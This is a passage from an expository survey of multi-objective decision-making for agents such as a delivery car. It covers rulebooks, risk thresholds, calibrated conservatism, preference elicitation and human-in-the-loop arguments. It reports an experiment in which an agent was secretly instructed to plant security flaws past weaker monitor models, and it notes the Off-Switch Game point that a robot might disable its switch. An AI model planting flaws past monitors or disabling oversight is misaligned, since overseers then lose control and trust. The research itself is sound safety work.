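| Time ranks above safety | C |
| Incomparable | A, B and C |
| Equal rank | A, B and C, until the designers merge the rules |

Wongpiromsarn, who helped to develop rulebooks, writes that a weighted sum corresponds to rules of equal rank and a lexicographic choice to a complete ranking. The claim about lexicographic choice follows from the definition, but the claim about weighted sums needs an extra step, because Censi and colleagues show that two rules of equal rank on their own only reproduce the Pareto test. Equal rank permits the designers to merge the rules into one, using a weighted sum or any other formula that rises whenever either violation rises. A weighted sum selects A or C (or leaves them tied), while adding the squares of the violations gives 49, 32 and 49 for A, B and C, and so selects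 B. Designers therefore face all the difficulties about weights again as soon as they give two rules equal rank.

Censi and colleagues use a blocked road to show why someone might leave rules incomparable. A car can stop behind an obstacle, squeeze past it within its lane, or cross the lane boundary by a shorter or a longer path. The rulebook gives top priority to getting past the obstacle and lowest priority to keeping the path short. Staying in lane and keeping clear of the obstacle fall in the middle, with neither ranked above the other. These rules eliminate stopping and the longer path but leave the other two options, which Censi and colleagues regard as useful freedom for whoever builds the car. The car will squeeze past if the builder ranks lane-keeping above clearance, and cross the boundary if the builder ranks clearance higher.

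Different people can settle different parts of the choice. Censi and colleagues prove that a manufacturer can rank two incomparable rules, merge two of equal rank or add a new rule at the bottom without reversing any strict preference in the original rulebook. Konstantin Slutsky suggests in the Iowa State University article that the law could put avoiding harm first, and each company could then decide whether staying in lane matters more than keeping away from the curb. Developers may also learn some priorities from data about how people drive.

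Publishing the order of the rules lets outsiders see whose interests it serves. In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car must either hit an object in its own lane or swerve and hit an oncoming vehicle. Their rulebook ranks avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car hits the object. This order limits the company's legal liability but does not necessarily minimize injuries. A regulator who reads the rulebook can object to it before any car faces the situation.

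Under Deb and colleagues' framework, an agent in an emergency may have no feasible set. Censi and colleagues' framework has no concept of infeasibility, so their car takes the least bad outcome when every outcome breaks a rule. The drawback is that a more important rule can override any rule below the top.

### How much risk to accept

The outcome of a planner's action is rarely certain. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives each rule a measure of risk and a threshold. The measure might be the average violation, the worst possible one, or the average over the worst few per cent of cases. Any risk at or below the threshold counts as zero, so that lower-priority rules can influence the decision.

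In her worked example, a car travels at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on a pavement 25 metres ahead. It can keep going, slow down gently, brake to a stop, or keep its speed and move over by a metre. Avoiding a collision has top priority, followed by staying in lane, and then by traffic flow and passenger comfort, which are incomparable. Some pedestrians may take a slowing car as an invitation to cross, so gentle slowing raises the chance of a collision from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, although it reduces the speed of impact from 15 to about 13.2 metres per second. Braking to a stop or moving over avoids a collision in every case. She chose these probabilities for illustration.

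Any of the four manoeuvres can come out best without a change in the order of the rules:

| Standard for collisions | Is moving over by a metre acceptable? | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| A 1-in-1,000 chance is acceptable | no | keep going |
| A 1-in-1,000 chance is too high | no | brake to a stop |
| A 1-in-1,000 chance is too high | yes | move over |
| An impact at 13.2 m/s is tolerable, one at 15 m/s is not | no | slow down gently |

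A published list of priorities is therefore only part of the criterion. Two companies could both truthfully say that their cars put avoiding collisions first, yet in the same situation one company's car could drive on and the other's could brake.

Generous thresholds can also bring back ties between optimal options. Wongpiromsarn proves that all options that meet every threshold are optimal and none is better than another. If a 1-in-1,000 chance of collision and a metre's deviation are both acceptable, keeping going ties with moving over. Unless the designers add another rule at the bottom of the list, the car has to pick between them.

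### Choosing within 50 milliseconds

The claim that a fixed criterion works at machine speed has some experimental support. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, describes an algorithm that takes the rules in order of priority. It divides the range of possible manoeuvres into boxes and evaluates the risk at the centre of each. If the designer knows how fast the risk can change between similar manoeuvres, the value at the centre gives upper and lower limits on the risk throughout the box. The algorithm discards boxes that can't contain the best manoeuvre and splits the widest one left. When it has finished with a rule or used the time allowed, it passes the remaining boxes to the next rule. It can stop at any time and return a manoeuvre, with a limit on how far it falls short of the best.

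She tested the algorithm on a simulated car joining a motorway lane between two others. The rules covered collisions, forcing the car behind to brake, following distance and comfort, in that order. The algorithm had 50 milliseconds per decision, which would allow 20 decisions a second. It took 50.3 milliseconds on average, returned the same manoeuvre in every run and found it within the first 22 milliseconds. In a separate test on an artificial problem with a known answer, it ruled out poor regions faster than two standard search methods did.

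The timing excludes most of the work, which is evaluating risk. The algorithm needed about 370 evaluations per decision, each using simulations of how the other drivers might react. Wongpiromsarn notes that a neural network usually replaces these simulations in practice, but she doesn't report how long the network would take. The limits also depend on an estimate of how fast the risk can change, and the guarantee fails if that estimate is too low. She obtained it by sampling pairs of manoeuvres and adding a safety margin.

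The test also shows how much a short description of the rules can leave out. The following-distance rule requires three seconds in front and behind, but its threshold allows an average shortfall of up to two seconds in the worst cases. Some allowance is necessary because the gap in the traffic is only about 5.3 seconds long, but a passenger who read "three-second rule" in a brochure would not expect it to permit one second.

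Before running the algorithm, the designer must turn the rulebook into a complete ranking. Wongpiromsarn merges the front and rear collision rules by taking the larger of the two violations. This doesn't meet the condition that Censi and colleagues set for merging rules. A manoeuvre with violations of 1 and 2 ties with one with violations of 2 and 2, so the car could choose the second even though the first dominates it. A further comparison among the tied manoeuvres would fix this.

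### Preferring the cautious option

Designers may also choose a criterion that limits the damage if the stated objectives are incomplete. An agent that has to free up disk space could prefer moving files to an archive over deleting them, because someone can undo the move. Other criteria favour the option that changes the least, or the one closest to a default such as waiting. The number of actions is a bad measure of how much an option changes, since deleting a database takes one action and backing it up before deleting it takes two.

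Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe two existing ways to measure such effects. Relative reachability penalizes actions that make desirable states harder to reach. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues published in 2020, penalizes actions that change how well the agent could pursue a list of other goals. In state s, it scores an action a by

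R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a₀).

R is the ordinary reward, a₀ is the default action, and Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do on goal i if it took action a first. The penalty covers gains as well as losses, so it also discourages the agent from acquiring abilities it doesn't need.

Suppose the delivery car's default is to wait, and its two extra goals are getting back to the depot and accepting another order. After waiting, it could score 10 on each goal. After A it could score 9 on each, and after B it could score 8 on each. C drains the battery, so the car could then score only 6 and 4. Before multiplication by λ, the penalties are 2/20 = 0.1 for A, 4/20 = 0.2 for B and 10/20 = 0.5 for C. If the ordinary reward is the equally weighted sum and λ is 1, the totals after subtracting the penalties are 5.4 for A, 4.8 for B and 5.0 for C, so the penalty breaks the tie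 between A and C in favour of A.

λ is hard to choose. If waiting earns a reward of zero, the car never leaves the depot when λ is above 55. When λ is close to zero, the penalty only breaks exact ties.

### Adjusting the penalty from experience

Overman and Bayati's own method sets λ automatically. It replaces the extra goals with scores from a group of overseers, which may be small language models or simple automatic checks. The penalty for an action is the sum of the differences between each overseer's score for it and that overseer's score for the default. After each decision, the method updates λ by

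λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α),

where ℓₜ is 1 if the action turned out to be harmful and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm that the designers are willing to accept, and η sets the size of the steps.

With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions offset one harmful one, so λ holds steady only if about one action in 20 does harm. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm is at most α, even if an adversary chooses the situations. They assume that the default never does harm and that the overseers always score other actions at least slightly differently from the default.

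They tested the method on 300 software repairs. For each repair, an agent wrote a minimal, a moderate and a thorough patch, and in about half the cases it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the thorough one. Ten weaker models reviewed the patches but could see only a small part of the surrounding code. The minimal patch was the default and never contained a planted flaw.

| Policy | Patches used that had a planted flaw | Repairs that worked |
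|---|---|---|
| Always use the minimal patch | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always use the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets, but the reviewers contributed less than this suggests. On these figures, a weighted coin that selected the thorough patch 17.6 per cent of the time and the minimal one otherwise would let through the same 9.7 per cent of flawed patches. About 15.0 per cent of its repairs would work, compared with 15.3 per cent for the calibrated method. The method's main advantage over the coin is that it finds the right rate without anyone knowing beforehand how often the thorough patch has a flaw. In another test, the rate of harm stayed within about two points of the target even though the share of flawed patches jumped from 20 to 80 per cent partway through.

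The results were better in a text-based adventure game with annotations for unethical acts. An agent that pursued only the game's rewards committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5 per cent and earned 54.0 points. With a target of 15 per cent, the violation rate fell to 12.7 per cent and the agent earned 55.5 points. With a target of 5 per cent, the rate fell to 6.2 per cent, but the agent earned only 39.5 points.

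Controlling an average suits small, frequent errors that someone can detect soon afterwards. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is less suited to very rare catastrophes. For example, a power station that keeps its accident rate below 5 per cent is still unsafe if one of those accidents is a meltdown.

### When the default does harm

The main objection to cautious criteria is that inaction can hurt people too. A car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash, and a power station controller that does nothing while pressure rises may cause an explosion. In Wongpiromsarn's related pedestrian example, a car that slows gently looks careful but becomes ten times more likely to hit someone.

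In the calibrated method, a harmful default could make further harm more likely. Each harm raises λ, and a higher λ pushes the agent further towards the default. Overman and Bayati rule this out in theory by assuming that the default is harmless, but they list the difficulty of finding such a default among their method's limitations.

One reply is that the default doesn't have to be inaction. In the adventure game, the default was whichever available action had the fewest violations, and the method counted only violations beyond that minimum. It therefore didn't penalize an agent for harm the agent couldn't avoid. Designers of a car could similarly make the default depend on the situation, for example by having the car continue to the next safe stopping place on a motorway but brake at a crossing.

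This reply works when the designers can tell which action is least harmful. Overman and Bayati tried four defaults in the software test, and the rate of flawed patches stayed within 1.1 percentage points of the target each time. That is encouraging about the controller, but the test counted only planted flaws as harm. A minimal patch that failed to fix a bug already exposing customers' data would have counted as harmless.

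## The view that the agent should ask what the person prefers

If the manufacturer fixes the criterion, every customer gets the same trade-off. One owner of a delivery car may accept four points less safety margin to gain three points of time, while another would refuse, so no single weight is right for both.

The case for asking is that the rules and objectives don't determine which of A, B and C to choose. If the car acts for somebody, that person's own trade-offs should decide, and asking is usually a better way to learn them than guessing. Deb and colleagues mention an agent that manages an implanted medical device and is allowed, but not required, to warn the patient of a malfunction that doesn't threaten life. Patients differ in how many such alerts they will tolerate, and they can easily tell the agent their limit.

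The implant is an easy case because the same patient gets both the warnings and the annoyance. Part of the delivery car's safety margin protects cyclists and pedestrians, and the owner's answer is not evidence of what they would accept. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) gives a harder example from the Nile Basin. Ethiopia, Sudan and Egypt need a 20-year plan for monthly water releases from four reservoirs. The objectives include reducing water shortages in Egypt and Sudan and generating hydropower in Egypt and Ethiopia. An engineer could calculate a plan using one government's weights, but the other two governments would have no reason to accept it.

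### Before, after or during the search

Osika and colleagues surveyed methods that help people choose from a set of undominated options. They distinguish three times at which to ask.

An agent can ask about preferences before it searches. The owner sets a weight when buying the car, and the car looks for the option with the highest weighted total without computing the whole Pareto front. Of the three approaches, only this one suits a car that decides once per second. But the owner has to say what a point of safety is worth without seeing any actual routes. Osika and colleagues cite research suggesting that preferences depend on context and that people often work them out only when they face a choice.

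If the agent asks *after* the search, the person compares real options with known scores. But the agent first has to find the whole front, which may take a long time, and the person then has to make sense of it. According to Osika and colleagues, a problem with five objectives can easily have hundreds of undominated options, and even three or four objectives can be overwhelming. The person may want only one of these options, as when a company chooses a car engine design to put into production. Charts help up to a point, but one that draws each option as a line across several parallel axes soon becomes hard to read.

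An agent that asks *during* the search finds a few options, asks about them and uses the answers to decide where to look next. If the owner prefers A to C, the car can ignore options that would appeal only to someone who cares more about speed. This reduces both the computation and the number of options the person has to read about, but the person has to stay available while the search runs, which is easier in forest management, one of Osika and colleagues' examples, than on a highway.

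### What a comparison reveals

Few people could say that they give safety a weight of 0.6. They can more easily say which of two deliveries they would prefer, and an agent can infer the weight from their answers.

Suppose the principal's *utility*, a number for how good an option is in their eyes, is a weighted sum with weight w on safety. The car knows the scores but not w, which could be anything from 0 to 1. As before, the totals are 2 + 7w for A, 5 for B and 9 − 7w for C. Each answer then rules out part of the range:

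| Question | If the person prefers the first | If the person prefers the second |
|---|---|---|
| A or C? | w is above 1/2 | w is below 1/2 |
| A or B? | w is above 3/7 | w is below 3/7 |
| B or C? | w is above 4/7 | w is below 4/7 |

If a person prefers B to both A and C, their answers contradict the formula, because w can't be both below 3/7 and above 4/7. Either one of the answers was a mistake or the person's utility isn't a weighted sum. Asking a question that looks redundant can therefore be useful.

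To allow for slips, many methods use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which treats each answer as partly random. The probability that the person chooses A over C is

1 / (1 + e^−(U(A) − U(C))) = 1 / (1 + e^(7 − 14w)),

where U stands for utility. Someone with w = 0.6 would choose A about 80 per cent of the time, and someone with w = 0.9 would almost always choose it. Conversely, if a person chose A in eight comparisons out of ten, the best estimate of w would be about 0.6.

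The formula assumes how much each point of utility affects the consistency of a person's choices. If the designers divided all the scores by ten, it would predict that the same person with w = 0.6 chooses A only 53 or 54 per cent of the time. A careful method therefore also estimates how reliable the answers are. Repeating "A or C?" isn't enough, because someone who picks the same option eight times out of ten could be a careful person with a mild preference or a careless one with a strong preference.

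### Choosing before anyone has answered

The car may have to act when it knows little or nothing about w. In a 2006 paper on eliciting utilities, Craig Boutilier and colleagues proposed using *minimax regret* in such situations. The regret of an option is the utility a person loses by getting it instead of their best option. For each option, the car finds the w that makes this loss largest. It then takes the option whose largest loss is smallest.

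| Option | Worst case | What the person would have preferred | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | w = 0, only time matters | C, worth 9 instead of 2 | 7 |
| B | w = 0 or w = 1 | C or A, worth 9 instead of 5 | 4 |
| C | w = 1, only safety matters | A, worth 9 instead of 2 | 7 |

The car therefore takes B, although no value of w makes B the best option. An owner whose utility function is this formula will always prefer another option, but by no more than four points.

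B's lead depends little on the extreme values of w, which may seem too unlikely to deserve much influence. If the car knew that w was between 0.4 and 0.6, the maximum regret would be 1.2 for B and 1.4 for A and C. B loses its lead only when the range around 1/2 is narrower than 3/7 to 4/7. A more serious weakness is that the result depends on which other options are available. If the car gains option F from the previous section, which scores 0 for safety and 13 for time, the maximum regrets become 11 for A, 8 for B, 7 for C and 9 for F. The car then switches from B to C, as it did when it minimized the distance to the ideal point.

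With the original three options, a single answer to "A or C?" reduces the maximum regret to zero. If the person says A, w is above 1/2, and A is the best option throughout that range. If the person says C, w is below 1/2, and C is the best option throughout that range.

"A or B?" is a slightly worse question. If the answer is B, w is below 3/7, and the car should take C, because everyone who prefers B to A under this formula prefers C to both. If the answer is A, w is above 3/7, and the car should take A. The maximum regret is then 1, because someone with w just above 3/7 would prefer C.

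### What a question is worth

Minimax regret doesn't use probabilities, but if the car has an estimate of how likely each value of w is, it can calculate how much an answer would improve its choice on average.

Suppose w is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Its average is then 0.5, so A and C have an expected utility of 5.5 each and B has 5. A car that maximizes expected utility without asking takes A or C, while one that minimizes the maximum regret takes B.

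If the car asks "A or C?", it gets the answer A half of the time, and w then averages 0.75. People who answer A get an average utility of 2 + 7 × 0.75 = 7.25 from A. By symmetry, those who answer C get 7.25 from C. Asking therefore raises expected utility from 5.5 to 7.25, which makes it worthwhile as long as the burden of asking is less than 1.75.

The loss from asking has to be measured in the same units as the utility. If asking only causes delay, and so lowers the time score of whatever the car does next, each point lost from that score lowers utility by half a point on average. Asking is then worthwhile if the delay lowers the time score by less than 3.5 points.

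Under this standard, "A or B?" is nearly as good, with a value of about 1.71. Mistakes in the answers matter more. If the owner answers wrongly one time in ten, regardless of w, the value of "A or C?" drops from 1.75 to 1.4, and if half the answers are wrong, it drops to zero. A question is also worthless when no answer could change what the car does. If the owner has already shown that w is above 1/2, the car should take A without asking.

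A language-model agent could ask these questions in everyday words and translate a free-form reply into limits on w. It would first have to recognise that a choice was worth asking about. The arithmetic assumes that it has done so, and that the person would give the same answer tomorrow.

### When safety and time do not simply add up

A weighted sum treats each point of time as equally valuable, however many points the car already has. Suppose the principal instead judges an option by its worst weighted shortfall from the ideal point, which is 9 on both objectives. The loss from an option with safety score s and time score t is

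max[w(9 − s), (1 − w)(9 − t)],

and lower is better. This is the *weighted Tchebycheff* criterion, named after a Russian mathematician. The loss is 7(1 − w) for A and 7w for C. For B it is the larger of 4w and 4(1 − w). B is now the best option for anyone with w between 4/11 and 7/11, or roughly 0.36 to 0.64.

The maximum regrets are still 7, 4 and 7, so the car still starts with B. But the answer to "A or C?" no longer identifies the best option. If the person says A, w is above 1/2, so B is best up to 7/11 and A is best above that. Without further information the car should switch to A, which has a maximum regret of 1.5, and it needs to ask "A or B?" to bring the regret to zero.

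If w is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the average loss without asking is 3 for B and 3.5 for A and C. Both standards now favour B. Asking "A or C?" reduces the average loss from 3 to 1.75, so the question is worth 1.25 instead of 1.75. An agent that wrongly assumed a weighted sum would overestimate the value of its first question and never ask the second.

Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, use a smoothed version of this criterion to train agents that take the weights as an input. These agents may choose at random and are evaluated by their average scores. In this setting too, a weighted sum tends to jump between extreme combinations of scores. The paper proves that the smoothed criterion behaves better in environments with finitely many situations and actions. Each set of positive weights selects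 exactly one combination of scores, which is Pareto-optimal, and every Pareto-optimal combination is best for some weights. The selected scores also change only gradually with the weights, provided that no weight comes too close to zero.

The delivery car may be allowed to choose between A and C at random, with whatever probabilities it likes. If the unsmoothed criterion then applies to average scores, the best policy is to take A with probability w. At w = 0.49, the car takes A on 49 per cent of trips, whereas with a weighted sum it would always take C.

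B is no longer Pareto-optimal in this version of the problem, because a fair coin toss between A and C has a higher average on both objectives. Ruling out B is reasonable for a company that only looks at its yearly figures. But a customer with w = 0.5 who judges each trip separately loses 3.5 points whichever way the coin lands, and would lose only 2 with B. Osika and colleagues make the same distinction between the value of average scores and the average value of separate outcomes. An agent would therefore need to ask about more than weights, and the answer to "A or C?" can't show whether the person judges averages or separate outcomes.

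### Learning the objectives as well

So far the car has had every option's scores, but designers often find it hard to write formulas for qualities such as comfort. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) proposes learning the scores from comparisons. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The agent in this paper has a separate reward for each objective.

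The method works as follows:

1. A teacher sees two short stretches of the agent's behaviour together with a set of weights.
2. The teacher says which stretch is better under those weights, or that neither is.
3. A neural network estimates the reward for each action on every objective. Training adjusts it until the weighted totals predict the teacher's answers through the Bradley–Terry formula.
4. An existing learning method trains the agent on the estimated rewards. The agent takes the weights as an input, so an operator can raise the weight on safety in bad weather without training it again.

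The method takes the weights as input and learns the scores, so it doesn't discover what anyone's weights are. The delivery car already has the scores but lacks the weights. Someone still has to choose the weights when the agent is deployed.

Mu and colleagues prove that if the estimated rewards always agree with the teacher's answers, maximizing their weighted total gives the best behaviour for the chosen weights. They also prove that collecting the best behaviours for every choice of weights gives only Pareto-optimal behaviours, and finds the whole front if it has no dents. If the front has dents, as at B, comparing behaviours on one objective at a time still recovers all of it.

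The proofs assume a teacher who can compare any two stretches of behaviour under any weights, and whose answers are consistent over time and never form a cycle. They also assume that the answers reflect a true, bounded reward, and that a behaviour that is best for some weights is also best for all weights close to them. The last assumption is false for the delivery car, whose best option switches from C to A at w = 0.5. This matters little, because trying one weight on either side of 0.5 is enough to find both options.

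Both methods also make a small error when options tie on an objective. Suppose an option scores 9 for safety and 1 for time. A dominates it, but the two are equally good when all the weight is on safety, so a search through the weights keeps both. The method for fronts with dents also keeps it, because that method removes an option only when another is strictly better on every objective. The search should exclude weights of zero, and the other method should remove an option when another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

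Mu and colleagues tested the method on three standard problems, as well as on a simulated energy store and a simulated three-lane highway. They compared it with an agent trained on the true rewards. On the highway, where the objectives were speed, keeping to the right-hand lane and avoiding collisions, the agent trained on comparisons had higher average utility across weights. It also had higher hypervolume, a measure of how much of the range of trade-offs a set of solutions covers. They suggest that learning from comparisons kept the highway agent from concentrating too early on immediate gains such as speed. The method also gave higher average utility on the energy problem, but it covered less of the range of trade-offs on a task of gathering gold and gems while avoiding enemies.

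A program, rather than a person, answered the questions by calculating from the true rewards, so the teacher never hesitated or made a mistake. In each round of feedback, it judged 300 pairs of stretches under ten sets of weights, giving 3,000 answers. The experiments show that comparisons can contain enough information to train an agent, but a method for human teachers would have to ask far fewer questions.

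### Letting people say that they cannot choose

In Mu and colleagues' method, the teacher gives the same answer, coded 0.5, whether two stretches are equally good or the comparison is unclear. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that answer moves the two estimated totals closer together. If the delivery car treated an owner's "I can't decide between A and C" the same way, it would estimate w to be close to 0.5.

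*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) adds "incomparable" to the answers a person can give when comparing two options, alongside preferring the first, preferring the second and calling them equal. Existing methods often discard comparisons that people can't make, but Drago and colleagues treat them as evidence that two objectives conflict. Unlike Mu and colleagues, they don't give the person any weights.

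Their model assigns a number to each answer, and the probability of an answer is proportional to e raised to that number:

- first option better: half the sum of δᵢ
- second option better: minus half the sum of δᵢ
- equal: α
- incomparable: γ√d × SD(δ) + β

Here δᵢ is the first option's lead on objective i, d is the number of objectives, and SD(δ) is the standard deviation of the leads. The parameters α and β set how readily a person calls options equal or incomparable, and γ sets how much conflict between objectives affects that person.

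To illustrate, we can apply the model to the delivery car with γ and α set to 0.5 and β set to 0. A leads C by 7 on safety and trails it by 7 on time. Because these leads vary widely, the model predicts that the person will call the pair incomparable about 97 per cent of the time. B leads D by 1 on both objectives, so the most likely answer is that B is better, at 47 per cent, and the probability of "incomparable" is only 17 per cent.

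Allowing the answer "incomparable" makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly in extreme cases has a *convex* loss function. A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so a program that keeps going downhill can't get stuck in a hollow above the lowest point. Without that shape, the program may settle on a poor estimate. Their error bound for such an estimate has a term that more data doesn't remove, and this term grows with the share of incomparable answers. For two objectives, they give a procedure that finds the best estimate by solving a limited number of convex problems.

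An agent that knew exactly how a person answers still couldn't fully identify that person's objectives. With two objectives, it could identify them from the answers except for which is which and how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives predict the same answers. The sum of a person's utilities across objectives is always identifiable, so an agent can find the behaviour with the highest total. The guarantees about other trade-offs hold in full for two objectives, are approximate for three and become what Drago and colleagues call "vacuous" for four or more. These results assume that the designer knows the number of objectives and that utility depends linearly on features the designer has already listed. Drago and colleagues illustrate the theory with a simulated grid world.

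Agents that take weights as an input don't always act on them reliably, whether the weights were learned or given. In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 19 test problems in which an agent distributes a city's resources among competing demands. They argue that hypervolume can hide failures, because an agent may score well overall by finding good solutions only some of the time, while a person who states one set of weights gets one solution, which may be bad. They therefore also measure what share of an agent's solutions are undominated, and whether its results follow the order of the stated preferences. On large problems, one type of neural network covered the range of trade-offs much better but followed the preferences for individual objectives less closely. That network could be a poor choice when a person has already answered questions about their preferences.

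### Choosing which options to show

An agent that waits until after the search to ask what the person prefers can shorten the list of options before showing it. Clustering, one of the methods that Deb and colleagues consider for large fronts, groups similar options so that the person can look at one from each group. The designer has to decide what counts as similar, because two routes may have the same scores but use different streets, or share most of their streets but have very different scores. Osika and colleagues describe a method for finding groups whose options are similar in both respects, which treats the grouping as a problem with two objectives.

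Boehmer and Wittmann (2025), in *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization*, study how to choose a list of fixed length. They compare three measures:

- *Uniformity* is the distance between the two closest options on the list. A high value means that the list has no near-duplicates.
- *Coverage* takes each option on the front, finds the distance to the nearest option on the list, and reports the largest of these distances. A low value means that every option has a similar one on the list.
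- *Directed coverage*, which they introduce, works like coverage but counts only the objectives on which the omitted option is better. It measures how much a person could lose by seeing the listed option instead.

The distance between two options is the sum of the differences in their scores. The delivery car has three options, so there are three possible lists of two:

| List | Uniformity (higher is better) | Coverage (lower is better) | Directed coverage (lower is better) |
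|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| A and C | 14 | 7 | 3 |
| B and C | 7 | 7 | 4 |

Directed coverage selects A and C. The omitted option, B, beats A by three points on time and C by three points on safety, so the list falls short of B by three. If A or C were left out instead, the shortfall would be four. Uniformity also selects A and C, while coverage is the same for all three lists.

If the list has room for only one option, both coverage and directed coverage select B, since it is the closest to the other two. With room for two, they select A and C and drop B. This does no harm if the owner's utility is a weighted sum, because A or C is then always better than B. But an owner who judges options by their worst shortfall, with w near 0.5, would prefer B and never see it. An agent that plans to show a shortlist therefore needs some idea of the shape of the owner's utility before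 it asks the first question.

To compare the measures more generally, Boehmer and Wittmann borrow a method from voting theory, where researchers state requirements for a fair election and check which voting rules meet them. They treat the options as candidates and the objectives as voters. None of the three measures meets more than two of their five requirements:

| Requirement | Uniformity | Coverage | Directed coverage |
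|---|---|---|---|
| A listed option that improves can stay on the list | no | no | yes |
| Splitting an option into two near-copies doesn't affect the list | yes | no | no |
| A listed option with the most extreme score on an objective can stay if that score becomes more extreme | yes | no | no |
| An option that clearly outperforms all others in total is always listed | no | no | yes |
| An option far away from all the others is always listed (if there are at least two places) | no | yes | no |

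The first requirement is the hardest to give up. Under uniformity or coverage, the car could stop offering a route after an engineer made it safer, because the improvement made it more like another route. Boehmer and Wittmann consider the first two requirements broadly desirable and think the other three depend more on the list's purpose. For example, someone who wants to see the full range of possibilities should be shown the distant option even if it is mediocre overall.

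These measures also depend on the units. If the designers multiply the time scores by ten, the coverage of A and B becomes 43, while the other two lists have 34. By this measure, the list of A and B is now worse than the others, though all three were equally good before and the routes haven't changed. The choice of units has therefore put the weights that the agent was going to ask about into the calculation before the person sees any options.

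Finding the best list is easy with two objectives. With three or more numerical objectives, Boehmer and Wittmann prove that the problem is *NP-hard* for all three measures, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every large front. If each objective is either met or not met, the problem is manageable for any fixed number of objectives, because d such objectives have at most 2ᵈ combinations of values.

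Boehmer and Wittmann compared the lists on 19 problems, six of which involved simulated agents performing a simple task. The lists contained between 5 and 25 per cent of each front. The choice of measure made a large difference. In the tests with simulated agents and lists containing 10 per cent of the front, the lists chosen for directed coverage left some options about three and a half times as far from the nearest listed option as the best lists did, and the lists chosen for coverage were about 80 per cent worse than the best on directed coverage. The average total score of the listed options differed by only a few per cent.

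The experiment uses formulas to evaluate each list, and no people choose from the lists. A study could show some people the whole front, with as much time as they want, and show others only a shortlist, then compare how often each group chooses an option like B.

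## The view that a human should make the choice

An agent that asks about preferences still makes the decision itself, using the answers as data. It could instead let a human decide. The delivery car would work out that A, B and C are undominated, show them to a human, and carry out the one the human picks. There are two independent arguments for this. One is that a trade-off between values should be made by someone who can be held accountable for it, and the other is that the human often knows something the agent doesn't.

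### Who answers for the trade-off

If the car passes a cyclist closely to save time and injures them, the cyclist can reasonably ask who decided that the time was worth the risk. A person who made that decision can give their reasons, admit a mistake, and lose their job over it, but the car can do none of these. Choosing at random makes matters worse. Wang (2026) points out in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that randomisation cuts the causal link between an agent's internal state and its choice, and so partly releases the agent from whatever accountability it might have had.

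Ruth Chang objects to settling important choices by coin toss, and she has a further reason for involving people. She holds that when a person's reasons don't decide between the options, they can commit themselves to one, which gives them a new reason for it. According to Wang, she favours keeping a human in the loop. Wang agrees that people can form a preference by deliberating, without learning any new facts, and argues that AI agents can't yet do the same. Some systems modify their own reward functions, but only within a framework that humans designed for human purposes. Even if agents could revise their objectives freely, it might be dangerous to let them.

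The argument from commitment suits some cases better than others. An owner deciding what kind of delivery business to run may well commit to putting safety first, but it is hard to see what a remote operator commits to when approving the two-hundredth route of a shift. An owner who commits to C also exposes cyclists to a risk they have not accepted. A human decision has authority only if it is made by someone entitled to make it, and for risks on a public road that may be a regulator rather than the car's owner.

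### Why an uncertain agent gains by waiting

The argument from information doesn't depend on accountability. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a game between a human and a robot whose goal is to do what is best for the human, although it isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, where U may be positive or negative. It has three possible moves:

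- It can act at once, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce the action and wait, so that the human can allow it or press the off switch.

A rational human who knows U allows the action if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so waiting yields whichever of U and 0 is larger. Therefore

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

where E stands for the robot's expectation. The left side is what the robot expects from waiting, and the right side is the better of its other two moves. Waiting can't be worse, because the human picks the better outcome in each case, while the robot has to make one choice for all the cases it considers possible. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative.

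The choice between A and C has the same structure, with C in place of switching off and U as the amount by which A beats C. The earlier totals give U = (2 + 7w) − (9 − 7w) = 14w − 7. If w is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, U averages zero, so a car acting alone does equally well on average with either option. But the larger of U and 0 averages 1.75, so letting the human choose raises expected utility from 5.5 to 7.25, just as a truthful answer to "A or C?" did.

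The result requires that the robot aims at the human's utility, that the human knows U and acts on it without error, and that waiting has no downside. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that in their game the human's decision is the only source of information about U. If there were another, the robot might have reason to disable its switch, learn what it needed, and then decide. The result also requires that U exists. If the owner regards A and C as incommensurable, the owner's choice can't reveal a hidden utility, and only the argument from authority supports leaving the choice to the owner.

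Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate human error with a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(override).

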